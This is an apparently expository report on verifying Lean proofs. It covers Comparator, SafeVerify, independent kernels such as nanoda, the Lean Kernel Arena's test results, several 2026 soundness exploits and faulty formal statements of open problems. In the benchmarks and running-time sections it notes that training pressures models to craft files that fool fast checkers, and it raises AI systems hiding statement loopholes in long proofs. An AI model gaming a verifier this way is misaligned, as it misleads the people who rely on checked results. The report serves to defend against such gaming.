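When Lean builds a project, it stores the declarations and proofs in compiled files. The tool lean4checker reads these files in a new process and sends every declaration through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a program added to the environment without a kernel check, as well as some bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. Lean has included the tool since version 4.28.0, under the name leanchecker.

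Lean4checker cannot check whether a file proves the theorem the user wanted. Carneiro pointed out in Rute's thread that an empty compiled file could therefore pass, and for the same reason the tool would not have caught the DeepSeek proofs. It also uses Lean's own kernel, so it repeats any mistake the kernel makes.

Users have to check the axioms separately, and the usual command, `#print axioms`, is not fully reliable. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves properties of Ethereum programs, reports that the command can miss axioms that a theorem depends on through imported inductive types. The project therefore used a custom search, which followed the references from all 102,116 constants in its library and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

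SafeVerify adds the missing comparison. The user supplies a target file with `sorry` in place of each proof, and the author supplies a submission. SafeVerify replays the submission through the kernel, checks that every target theorem is present with the same type, and rejects nonstandard axioms. In May 2025, Carneiro noticed that it did not check the files a submission imports, so an author could put unchecked material in a second file. GasStationManager replied that his own service accepted only single files, which it compiled against a fixed installation of Lean. Leaving imports unchecked was therefore safe for his service but not for a project with many files.

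### Comparator, step by step

Rute wanted an official tool for this job, and in October 2025 the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, was building one. Its developer, Henrik Böving, described the design when Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked about it. Comparator starts from a challenge file that the user has written or carefully read. For the theorem about doubling from the beginning of the report, the file would be:

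```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := sorry
```

The author supplies a solution file with the same definition and statement, a proof in place of `sorry`, and any extra lemmas and tactics the proof needs. A short configuration file names the theorem and the permitted axioms.

Comparator first builds each file in a sandbox. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, programs in the solution can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build directory and the operating system's device files. Böving says these restrictions also block network access.

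A separate program, again in a sandbox, then exports each compiled file as text. Lean's compiled files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so just loading a file from an attacker is dangerous. The exported text has no such addresses. An attacker who took over the export program could only send Comparator different text, which Comparator would check like any other.

Comparator next collects every declaration that the challenge's statement uses, directly or through other definitions, and requires the solution to contain the same declarations. For `double_eq` these include `double`, the natural numbers, addition and multiplication. A solution that changed the meaning of `double` or of the plus sign would fail this check. The comparison is literal, so Comparator would also reject a solution that proved `2 * n = double n`, although that is equivalent to the challenge's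 statement.

Some declarations must always match, even if the statement doesn't mention them, because the kernel treats them specially. In the 2025 discussion, Böving conceded that an author might tamper with a part of Lean's basic library that the challenge did not use. The current comparison prevents this, as well as the exploit of fast arithmetic that Carneiro described, which depends on replacing that library.

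After the comparison, Comparator follows the references in the proof and rejects it if it depends on an axiom outside the permitted list. An unfinished proof fails at this step. Finally, Comparator checks the whole exported solution with Lean's kernel, including everything the solution uses from Mathlib. If the user has enabled the independent checker nanoda, it must also accept the export.

In October 2025, the checking logic without the sandboxing and export took only 176 lines of code. Users nevertheless have a lot to trust:

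| Tool | What it compares with the user's statement | How it reads the proof | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Nothing | From compiled files | The kernel, the compiled files' format, the statement as the author's file presents it, and the computer that built the file |
| SafeVerify | The target's declarations, including theorem statements | From compiled files | The kernel, the compiled files' format, the target file and the imports |
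| Comparator | The statement and every declaration it uses | From a text export | The kernel (with nanoda, that at least one of the two rejects the invalid proof), Comparator itself, the sandbox and the challenge file |

All three also depend on Lean's logic, the operating system and the hardware. Comparator's guarantee further requires that the user has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because the author's code could then have altered the challenge file or the libraries it imports.

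Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, and Comparator can't check whether the answer is acceptable. In an example from its documentation, the solver must supply a proposition P and prove that the Riemann Hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could choose the Riemann Hypothesis itself as P, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's developers therefore require a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver fills in a definition. Even when there is no definition to fill in, Comparator can't verify that the challenge states the right theorem.

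### An invalid proof that passed SafeVerify

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January 2026, gives a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted. The proof's axiom list contained only `propext`. A program in the file had created a malformed object in memory and passed it to the kernel as a natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic then produced contradictory results about the number's size.

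Comparator rejected the proof even though it had no test for this trick. The export wrote the object as an ordinary number, which removed the contradiction.

GasStationManager published a fix for SafeVerify about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify was supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, Lean's label for code that can break the language's usual guarantees. But it checked for them after the replay, which had already left them out. It now checks before the replay.

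The participants disagreed about where the fault lay. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic should handle bad input. Böving replied that the numbers were incidental, because an attacker could probably craft compiled files that misled the kernel in other ways, and the kernel could not guard every memory access. He saw everyday Lean as a fast way for well-intentioned users to check proofs, and thought anyone facing an adversary should use a checker that never loads the author's compiled files. His argument is stronger for people who must accept proofs from strangers. SafeVerify's repair stops files that use a forbidden kind of definition, while the text export removes the malformed objects.

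### The bug in Lean 4.32.1

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The kernel already checked theorems and ordinary definitions for stray variables, but it did not check the values of opaque definitions, which Lean never unfolds. A finished definition must not contain a stray variable, because an expression such as x + 1 has no definite value if x is undefined.

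An exploit had to run in the kernel's own process. Comparator runs the author's programs in the sandbox and the kernel outside it, so the bug did not affect Comparator, as Lean's release notes confirm.

Separating the two does not protect against every kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the kernel fixes from that summer, five of which repair definite soundness problems. Two of those five problems, including the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, could affect Comparator because they survived the export. The other three could not. The notes recommend using external checkers such as nanoda as well.

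### Proofs that depend on compiled code

In September, Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a compiled calculation. Authors use compiled calculations when Lean's kernel would take too long, and Lean adds the result as an axiom. For a slice of text starting at an enormous position, the logical definition of Lean's slicing function gave empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. Lean could prove the first result by ordinary means and accept the second as an axiom, which produced a contradiction.

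Trail of Bits found the flaw while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Despite the blue check marks, the axiom list had a fourth entry recording the compiled calculation. Comparator would reject such a proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. According to Lean's reference manual, external checkers cannot confirm compiled calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Up to version 4.28, these proofs all listed the same general axiom about trusting the compiler. Since 4.29, the standard tactics add a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can count them.

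Honest authors also use compiled calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that multiplying two 3×3 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1 takes at least 23 multiplications, and its main proof runs compiled checkers over a large number of cases. The paper lists what this adds to the trusted computing base: Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler and an arithmetic library. It also describes how a false result could become an axiom by accident. Lean finds the compiled checkers by name without confirming that they came from the current definitions, so it could run a program left over from an earlier build. A second formal proof avoids the problem by doing every calculation in the kernel. Whether such a proof is feasible depends on the calculation, but for a famous result it is a good reason to trust the compiled version more.

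### Benchmarks, prizes and open problems

Benchmarks have adopted Comparator most fully. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system got credit only if Comparator accepted its proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

The benchmark runs the model and the checker in separate containers without network access. Only the model's Lean source text passes to the checker, so altering the model's own copy of Lean or Mathlib would not affect the check. Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox as the parts that must still be trusted. Their claim that an accepted proof is definitive is therefore slightly too strong, because a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof could still make the checker accept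 an invalid proof.

The alternatives to Comparator also have drawbacks. Another benchmark of open problems, which relies on a separate checking program written for each problem, removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. The First Proof project used thirty expert referees to grade 39 solutions written in ordinary mathematical language, and would need comparable effort for every new system it tested. Comparator needs neither problem-specific programs nor expert grading, but it rejects correct arguments that a model can't express in Lean, often because Mathlib lacks a standard result.

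The Lean FRO's own benchmark, LeanEval, also counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution, and it always requires nanoda's agreement.

The tools have been tested less on proofs submitted for prizes. The Lean FRO developed Comparator to support the AIMO competitions for AI mathematics on Kaggle, and the reference manual recommends it for proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards. Hanson pointed out that his January construction could in principle have been used to claim bounties on one such marketplace. The marketplace was paying in play money because its developer was not yet confident that the site was robust.

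Mathematicians have begun to use Comparator in their papers too. In December 2025, Rute described it as at best in beta when he discussed standards for claimed solutions of open problems. By October 2026, *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) had reported that Comparator checked eight of its theorems with both kernels. The project also changed constants in the challenge file, and Comparator correctly rejected the proof. Other authors could easily copy this test, which shows that the comparison is really taking place.

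The check in the same paper reused files compiled earlier outside the sandbox. The paper acknowledges that Comparator's guarantee against an adversarial proof assumes a clean build. This matters little for authors checking their own work, but a sceptical outsider would have to repeat the check from the source files.

### Running time and set-up

Böving reported in 2025 that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof about an Erdős problem, including the parts of Mathlib the proof used. That is quick for a final check, but during training a developer may have to check thousands of attempts while expensive graphics processors sit idle.

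*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) compares three checkers on 1,000 user requests to the Lean service of the same name, which is run by the company Axiom Math. The median time per request was 95.7 seconds for Comparator, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 0.97 seconds for verify_proof, the company's own checker. With four requests running at a time, the whole set took Comparator 42 hours and verify_proof about two and a half. Comparator failed to finish 62 requests within the ten-minute limit.

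verify_proof saves time by assuming that Lean sent every declaration through the kernel in the normal way. It still compares statements and rejects `sorry` and extra axioms. On the 938 requests that Comparator finished, the two always agreed. SafeVerify wrongly rejected seven valid proofs because it mistook the internal names of some private lemmas for missing declarations.

The agreement is limited evidence against false acceptances, because only 58 of the 938 verdicts were acceptances. Even if Comparator was right about all 58, the result is compatible with about 5% of verify_proof's acceptances being false. Xin and colleagues also say that someone could deliberately write a file to fool their checker, and training puts pressure on a model to find such a file. A developer could limit the risk by running the fast checker first and Comparator only on the files it accepts. In this sample,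 that would have meant about 60 slow checks instead of 1,000.

Böving declined to add a fast mode to Comparator because "Comparator accepted it" would then no longer have a single meaning. He suggested that people who want speed treat theorems from a trusted library as axioms, which avoids rechecking their proofs.

Comparator has become easier to set up. In mid-2026, users had to install the sandbox and a version of the export program that matched their project's version of Lean, and compile nanoda separately. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists a new Comparator release for nearly every Lean release between April and October, so the tool is well maintained, but users had to keep the versions aligned. By November, Comparator, the export program and nanoda all came with Lean, according to Lean's instructions for LeanEval. Users still need a Linux computer and a separate sandboxing program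 called bubblewrap.

Comparator protects the computer only while Comparator is running. Vlad Tsyrklevich, a participant in the January discussion, was more worried about people who open a stranger's proof in an editor to read it. The editor also runs the file's programs, normally without a sandbox. An attacker who compromised a Mathlib reviewer's computer this way could reach everyone who runs Mathlib's code.

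## Independent implementations of the same proof checker

The text export that protects Comparator from malicious files also lets users check a proof with a program other than Lean's kernel. This second program can reject an invalid proof that the kernel accepts, provided it doesn't have the same bug. Several false proofs from the summer of 2026 and a public test suite give some idea of how often the two programs share a bug.

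### Replaying a proof outside Lean

Lean users create the export with a program called lean4export. It writes out the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on, down to the definition of the natural numbers. Each expression gets a number so that later ones can refer to it. In simplified form, the proof `Nat.le_refl 5` becomes:

```
expression 1: the constant Nat.le_refl
expression 2: the number 5
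expression 3: expression 1 applied to expression 2
```

An expression that occurs a thousand times needs to appear in the file only once, but exports can still be very large. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares programs for checking Lean proofs, uses an export of all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. According to the site's *Test "mathlib"*, this file has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes.

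The second checker starts with an empty environment and works through the declarations one at a time, as Lean's kernel does. It doesn't run the tactics that produced the proof, and Lean doesn't have to be installed.

A checker can trust some parts of the file or work them out again. For each inductive type, the file includes the recursor that Lean's kernel generated and the rules for computing with it. A checker that copies these also copies any mistakes in them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a program that derives the computation rules itself. The program itself also determines whether a recursor may compute without examining the proof it is applied to.

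All these checkers depend on lean4export. If it exported a different theorem from the one in the author's file, every checker could correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. To catch that, someone has to look at the statement the second checker received.

### What makes a checker independent

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main external checker for Lean. Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a port of the C++ kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the port probably shares some bugs with the original and that "it's not really an independent implementation". A port can still catch errors specific to the C++ code, but it will usually repeat a mistake in the method.

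Writing a checker in a different programming language helps if the language brings different supporting software. Lean's kernel runs on the Lean runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to free it. Until August 2026, someone with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could make this count overflow, causing the runtime to free an object that was still in use. An attacker could turn this error into a proof of `False`. The Lean project reported that nanoda and other checkers that don't use the Lean runtime were unaffected. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so it uses that runtime.

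The same release required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Older versions contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. A checker that uses different arithmetic code will catch these errors, whoever wrote it.

Two checkers can also use different algorithms. Lean's kernel used to group expressions it had found equal and treat all members of a group as equal. This is correct in mathematics, where a = b and b = c imply a = c. But the kernel's comparison procedure doesn't find every equality, so it could fail to match a with c directly and then succeed after comparing each of them with b. The result depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the flaw with the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent used it to produce two proofs of `False`. According to Lean, nanoda rejected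 both proofs, as did lean-inductive-models, a new checker by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

This flaw caused the faulty recursor described earlier. Lean lists four affected versions of the official kernel, from 4.28.0 to a development version dated 1 August 2026. All four would have accepted the same proof.

Four checkers in the Arena appear to share a design, although they are written in three languages: con-leche in Lean, con-ron and con-ron-stream in Rust, and con-agua in x86-64 assembly. Their names are related, and they are the only checkers that accept one of the Arena's tests, a corner case for which either answer is allowed. Of the other checkers, one declines the test and 31 reject it.

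Complete independence is hard to achieve even without copying code. Ullrich told Shanabrook that anyone writing a new checker has to consult the C++ kernel for details that the written rules leave out. The rules also change. Lean 4, officially released in 2023, came with several kernel extensions (Broekhoff 2025), which outside checkers then had to implement too. The same person may also work on both the official kernel and an outside checker. Breitner, for instance, has written his own checker and reviewed repairs to the kernel.

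### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof". It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Paulson announced it on Machine Logic, writing that Lean had checked the proof and nanoda had double-checked it, before telling readers that it was wrong.

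On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. They pushed a fix within an hour. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The developers released Lean 4.32.2 the same day and recommended that anyone checking potentially malicious proofs also update nanoda.

The false proof needed two bugs, one in each program. Lean's kernel left parameters of nested types unchecked, so an author could hide an ill-typed expression there. Nanoda did check those parameters, so the hidden expression also had to be one that nanoda would wrongly accept.

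Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes the expression that did this. Lean has record-like types called structures, and a projection takes a field out of a structure. The hidden expression applied a projection for structure C to a value of an unrelated structure, W, which is like looking up the "date of birth" field on an invoice. The older version of nanoda didn't check which structure a projection named, so it missed the mismatch.

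Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, so Kumar's proof passed only out-of-date versions of nanoda. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. Installing updates promptly would have been a good defence if the model had read the report, but would have offered much less protection if it could find both bugs unaided.

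Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel because its treatment of inductive types follows the kernel's C++ code. That bug alone, without the nanoda exploit, would have been enough to mislead a user who chose Lean4Lean as the second checker.

### Whether independent checking still works

De Moura concluded in the postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof required two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that users need current versions of both implementations.

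This is true of Kumar's proof. Someone who ran the newest nanoda on 25 July would have seen it reject the file, three days before Lean's developers knew about their own bug. But updating protects users only from bugs that someone has already reported. Before nanoda's fix, the newest versions of both programs were vulnerable, and an author who knew both bugs could have used this construction against a user who had followed all the advice.

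*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could also tell that it was cheating. But Kumar wasn't trying hard to hide the trick, and a similar one would be harder to find in 17 million lines. The same paper predicts that within a year an incorrect proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny, though the other party to the bet disputes this.

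A bug that Lean's developers fixed in August is a harder test of de Moura's reasoning. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must prevent users from extracting data from them. For example, the proposition that a natural number exists can be proved using either 0 or 1 as the example. If users could extract the example from a proof, they could derive 0 = 1, because Lean treats the two proofs as equal.

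To enforce this restriction, the kernel has to determine whether an expression is a proposition. It simplified the expression's type and checked whether the result was `Prop`, the type of propositions. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected it. The kernel then skipped the restriction, which let an author extract data from a proof and derive `False`. Nanoda accepted the same false proof. Lean's description mentions no second, unrelated flaw like the one Kumar's proof needed.

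So one proof could get past both programs, apparently by exploiting a single weakness. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean did not have this bug. Here the port would have been the better second checker, although nanoda had the better record in the other cases:

| Flaw in Lean's kernel or runtime | Result with nanoda | Result with Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters of nested types (Collatz) | An older version accepted the proof because of another bug; the current version rejected it | Shared the bug |
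| Equality that depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Mistaken test for propositions | Accepted the proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Overflowing reference counts | Unaffected | Uses the affected runtime |

De Moura's practical advice is still sound, since nanoda would have helped in three of the four cases, but his reason for it doesn't hold in general. An invalid proof doesn't always need a separate bug in each checker to pass, because two authors can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Running nanoda and Lean4Lean together would have covered more of these cases than either alone, even though one of them is a port.

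Repairing a shared mistake can take more than one attempt. After the developers corrected the test for propositions, they found that the code for inductive types had its own copy of the faulty test. Selsam submitted another exploit, generated by OpenAI's models, and the developers added it to their test suite.

#### A search with Claude

In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False` in several proof checkers. The search produced seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

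These numbers don't rank the checkers by reliability. Stérin cautioned that the model had received unequal expert hints for the different systems. A count of zero also depends on who searched and which model they used. By late August, people working with newer models had found several soundness bugs in the official kernel, including the one that Lean credits to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nanoda had proved useful in 2022, when it caught a bug in Lean's arithmetic, but the search showed that the second checkers had exploitable bugs of their own. A bug in nanoda makes it less likely to stop an invalid proof, but doesn't by itself cause a false acceptance if the user also requires Lean's kernel to agree. The risk is greater for users who run nanoda alone for its speed.

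### The Lean Kernel Arena

After the Collatz case, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more tests and more independent checkers. The Arena brings many of these together. On 28 November 2026, it listed 36 checkers and variants in 14 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Thirteen were in Rust.

The suite had 277 tests, of which 97 contain an invalid proof that the checker should reject and 150 contain a valid proof that it should accept. The other 30 are corner cases with no required answer, because nobody knows of a way to exploit them and they rarely matter in practice. Some tests are tiny tutorial files, each about a single rule. Others are full libraries, or files that make particular calculations slow.

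A checker can decline a test if it lacks a feature the test needs, and the Arena also counts a crash or a timeout as declining. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by their time on Mathlib, and finally by how many tests they decline. This order puts safety first, but it favours checkers that give no answer over those that reject valid proofs. Overfull, the checker in TeX, declines 75 tests and can't finish Mathlib, yet it ranks above Lean4Lean, which answers every test but rejects seven valid proofs.

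One of those seven is a 1.5-gigabyte file called navier-stokes-euler, which Lean's kernel and nanoda both accept. Anyone who required Lean4Lean's agreement would have to spend time investigating a disagreement over a valid proof, though this is a much less serious problem than accepting an invalid one.

Times in the Arena are in virtual CPU minutes. The site counts the instructions a checker executes and assumes a speed of six billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable. The measure ignores any time saved by working in parallel. Here are the results for seven checkers:

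| Checker | Language | Virtual CPU minutes for Mathlib | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| rpylean | Python | 1.6 | 4 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| tenet-jvm | Java | 21.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | 33.7 | 0 | 0 |
| kiota | Rust | 36.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 | 0 | 7 |

Of the 36 checkers, 25 accepted Mathlib within the time limit. Adding nanoda to a check by the official kernel increases the computing time by about half, and nanoda needs 5.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with the kernel's 9.9. Computing time and memory are therefore weak reasons to skip a second checker, at least for a proof no larger than Mathlib.

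The corner cases also give a rough measure of how similar two checkers are. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, Lean's kernel gives a definite answer on 28 of them and times out on the other two. Lean4Lean gives the same answer on 25 of the 28, and nanoda on 23. By this measure, nanoda resembles the official kernel almost as closely as Lean4Lean, the port, does. But there are few tests, and two checkers can agree because both implement a rule correctly.

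### Invalid proofs that several checkers accept

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs. The other nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times, across 14 tests. In seven of those tests, at least two checkers accepted the invalid proof. In one of the seven, on the computation rules for nested types, six did.

Some of this overlap comes from obvious relatives. Metalean-slow and metalean-fast are built from the same version of the same source code, and all four of the invalid proofs that the slow one accepts also get past the fast one. Nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran share a name and two mistakes. If each of these pairs counts as one family, the nine checkers reduce to seven families. Yet all seven shared tests still got past more than one family:

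| Invalid test | Families that accept it |
|---|---|
| const-level-arity | canonical-min, rpylean |
| inductive-undeclared-universe | nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel |
| nested-name-capture | metalean, nanoclo |
| nested-rec-hijack | metalean, rpylean |
| nested-rec-rule-nfields | metalean, nanoclo |
| rec-rule-proof-irrel | lazylean, nanoclo |
| rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested | lazylean, metalean, nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel |

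If the families had made their mistakes independently, about two of the 97 tests would have got past more than one family, given their individual error rates. The actual number was three and a half times as high. This doesn't prove that separate authors made the same mistakes, because some of the families may have common ancestors that their names don't reveal.

The subject of the tests probably explains part of the excess. Five of the invalid tests have "nested" in their names, and each was accepted by at least one checker. Only nine of the other 92 were. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of varying difficulty predicts this pattern, and the mistake by Lean's own developers that led to the Collatz disproof also involved nested types. In November, only metalean-fast still gave the wrong answer on the test based on that bug, though four other checkers gave no answer.

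A user's choice of two checkers matters a great deal. Among the nine checkers that made mistakes, 18 of the 36 possible pairs accept at least one of the same invalid tests, and only two of those 18 pairs consist of obviously related checkers. A pair that includes any of the other 27 checkers would have caught every invalid test.

These figures can't serve as error rates for new proofs, because the suite is not a random sample. Its invalid tests combine known bugs with elementary exercises that almost every checker passes. Developers can also download the suite and correct their checkers until they pass. The official kernel's perfect score in November includes tests based on bugs it had in July and August. The overlap is better evidence about where mistakes cluster than about how often new false proofs will get past two checkers.

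### Translating a proof into another logic

All the checkers in the Arena implement Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, every checker could implement it correctly and still accept a proof of `False`. Guarding against this requires a proof in a different logic.

One way is to write the proof again. Ramos and colleagues dated their Isabelle verification of the Jacobian counterexample 20 July 2026, the day Alpöge announced the map. They could work that fast because the claim concerns one explicit map and the proof is mostly calculation. Rewriting a proof with millions of lines would be a much larger project, although an AI system might do much of the work.

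The alternative is to translate the existing proof by machine. How much protection this gives depends on the target.

OpenTheory is a format for moving proofs between systems based on higher-order logic, such as HOL Light and HOL4. It records a proof as a series of basic inferences, which the receiving system repeats with its own kernel. This will probably expose a bug in the first kernel, but it would not expose a flaw in higher-order logic itself, since both systems use it.

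Dedukti is a checker for many logics. Its users describe a logic by declaring symbols and giving rules for rewriting expressions. For example, one rule can define what it means to prove that p implies q:

```
Prf (imp p q)  -->  Prf p -> Prf q
```

In Dedukti, one such rule defines a proof that p implies q as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. With enough rules like this, Dedukti can use one small program to check proofs from Rocq, HOL Light and other systems. But if the rules faithfully describe an inconsistent logic, Dedukti will accept a proof of `False` in it. Dedukti therefore provides a new checker but not, by itself, a new logical foundation, which requires a further translation of the theorem into another logic.

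Metamath's main library is based on set theory. Carneiro has written a converter that turns OpenTheory proofs into Metamath proofs, representing types as sets. The resulting theorems no longer depend on the rules of higher-order logic. A similar translation from Lean would need stronger assumptions than ordinary set theory, because Lean's universes correspond to inaccessible cardinals in Carneiro's consistency proof.

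Users don't have to trust the translator to get the proof right, since the target system will reject a faulty step, but the translator does have to get the statement right. If it turned "every even number" into "some even number", the target system might well accept a proof of the weaker claim. Someone therefore has to read the translated statement, or prove it equivalent to one written by hand in the target system.

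Using an imported theorem with the target system's library can be difficult even when the translation is correct. A theorem about natural numbers may use the source system's definition of them, while the library uses another. Before anyone can combine the theorem with the library, they have to prove that the two definitions agree. The same is true of real numbers, polynomials and every other concept in the statement.

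Translation also makes the proofs longer, because a translator from Lean to Metamath has to write out every calculation that Lean's kernel does automatically. It also has to reconstruct why the kernel accepted two types as equal, since the stored proof doesn't record this. A proof that depends on heavy computation in the kernel could become far too long to store.

None of the bugs described here was in Lean's rules, so most users will gain more from another up-to-date Lean checker than from a translation. Nanoda can check all of Mathlib in about 15 minutes, whereas a translation may need a new tool and a lot of work to match the definitions. Translation makes the most sense for a result that many later proofs will depend on, and a translator built for one such result can be reused for the next.

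## Whether the formal statement matches the announced claim

A proof checker receives the theorem's statement along with the proof. If the statement doesn't match the announced claim, all 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena could work perfectly and still accept the proof. Comparator doesn't prevent this, because the mistake may be in the challenge file.

### How one definition can make an open problem easy

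A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists. Here is a faulty attempt to state in Lean that there are none:

```
def IsPerfect (n : Nat) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n
theorem no_odd_perfect (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) (ho : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n := sorry
```

In Mathlib, `n.divisors` includes n itself. If n is greater than 1, the sum of its divisors includes both 1 and n, so it is at least n + 1 and can't equal n. The theorem therefore takes only a few lines to prove, and the proof doesn't use the assumption that n is odd. With `properDivisors`, which leaves n out, the statement becomes the open conjecture that no odd perfect number exists.

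A missing condition can do the same damage. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers, that is, whether for every N there is a perfect number greater than N. If the formal statement omits "greater than N", it becomes trivially true, because 6 works for every N. Mistakes like these are easy to spot in a two-line statement, but in one about fluids or quantum fields they can be buried several definitions deep.

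### A faulty statement of the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. In late 2025, David Budden, formerly associated with DeepMind, claimed he would soon produce a Lean proof that the equations are well behaved. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, Freeman (2026) asked Lean users about this claim. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, looked at the formal statement Budden said he was using, which came from a public collection of Millennium problems in Lean.

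Skrivan quickly found several faults. The file defined each solution's lifetime T as a real number, but required T to equal infinity for a solution that lasted forever. No real number is infinite, so no solution could qualify as lasting forever. The file also let whoever supplied a solution choose the region where the equations had to hold. It gave a default region, apparently because its author thought users couldn't change a default. Someone who chose the empty region would satisfy every equation, because there would be no points at which to test them.

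Another participant, Mirek Olšák, used these faults to write two short proofs, one showing that no flow stays smooth forever and one showing that no flow ever breaks down. He also noticed that the main statement joined the two possible answers with "or". If the answers had been exact opposites, as one would expect, the statement would have been true by logic alone, like "it will rain or it won't".

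Budden's claim failed for a simpler reason, which Rute pointed out in the discussion: Budden had never shown anything close to a working proof. Skrivan was more concerned that an AI system would find one of these loopholes and slip it into the middle of a long, serious-looking proof. Rute thought a claimed solution of a Millennium problem would attract enough scrutiny to expose such a trick, and worried more about smaller theorems that few people would examine.

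Repairing the statement took most of the year. According to the collection's own history in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, its maintainers closed the empty-region loophole in April 2026 and removed the "or" in June. It returned in July, and they removed it again in September. An independent review that month led to further corrections, including one to the degree of smoothness that the Navier–Stokes statement required.

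### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a flow that breaks down. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description offers four alternatives, A to D. Proving A or B would show that solutions stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims C and D.

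The documentation for its Lean code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the two theorems more exactly. Both hold for every positive viscosity. The first is that, in unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. The second is a similar claim about flows that are periodic in space, without the energy condition.

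The formal statement seems to match the official prize problem, though its external force raised doubts. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the force the crux, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company was unsure whether the two matched. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the prize version allows a force as long as it is smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told the magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved. The theorem is still narrower than "fluids can blow up", since it doesn't settle whether a fluid can do so without an external force.

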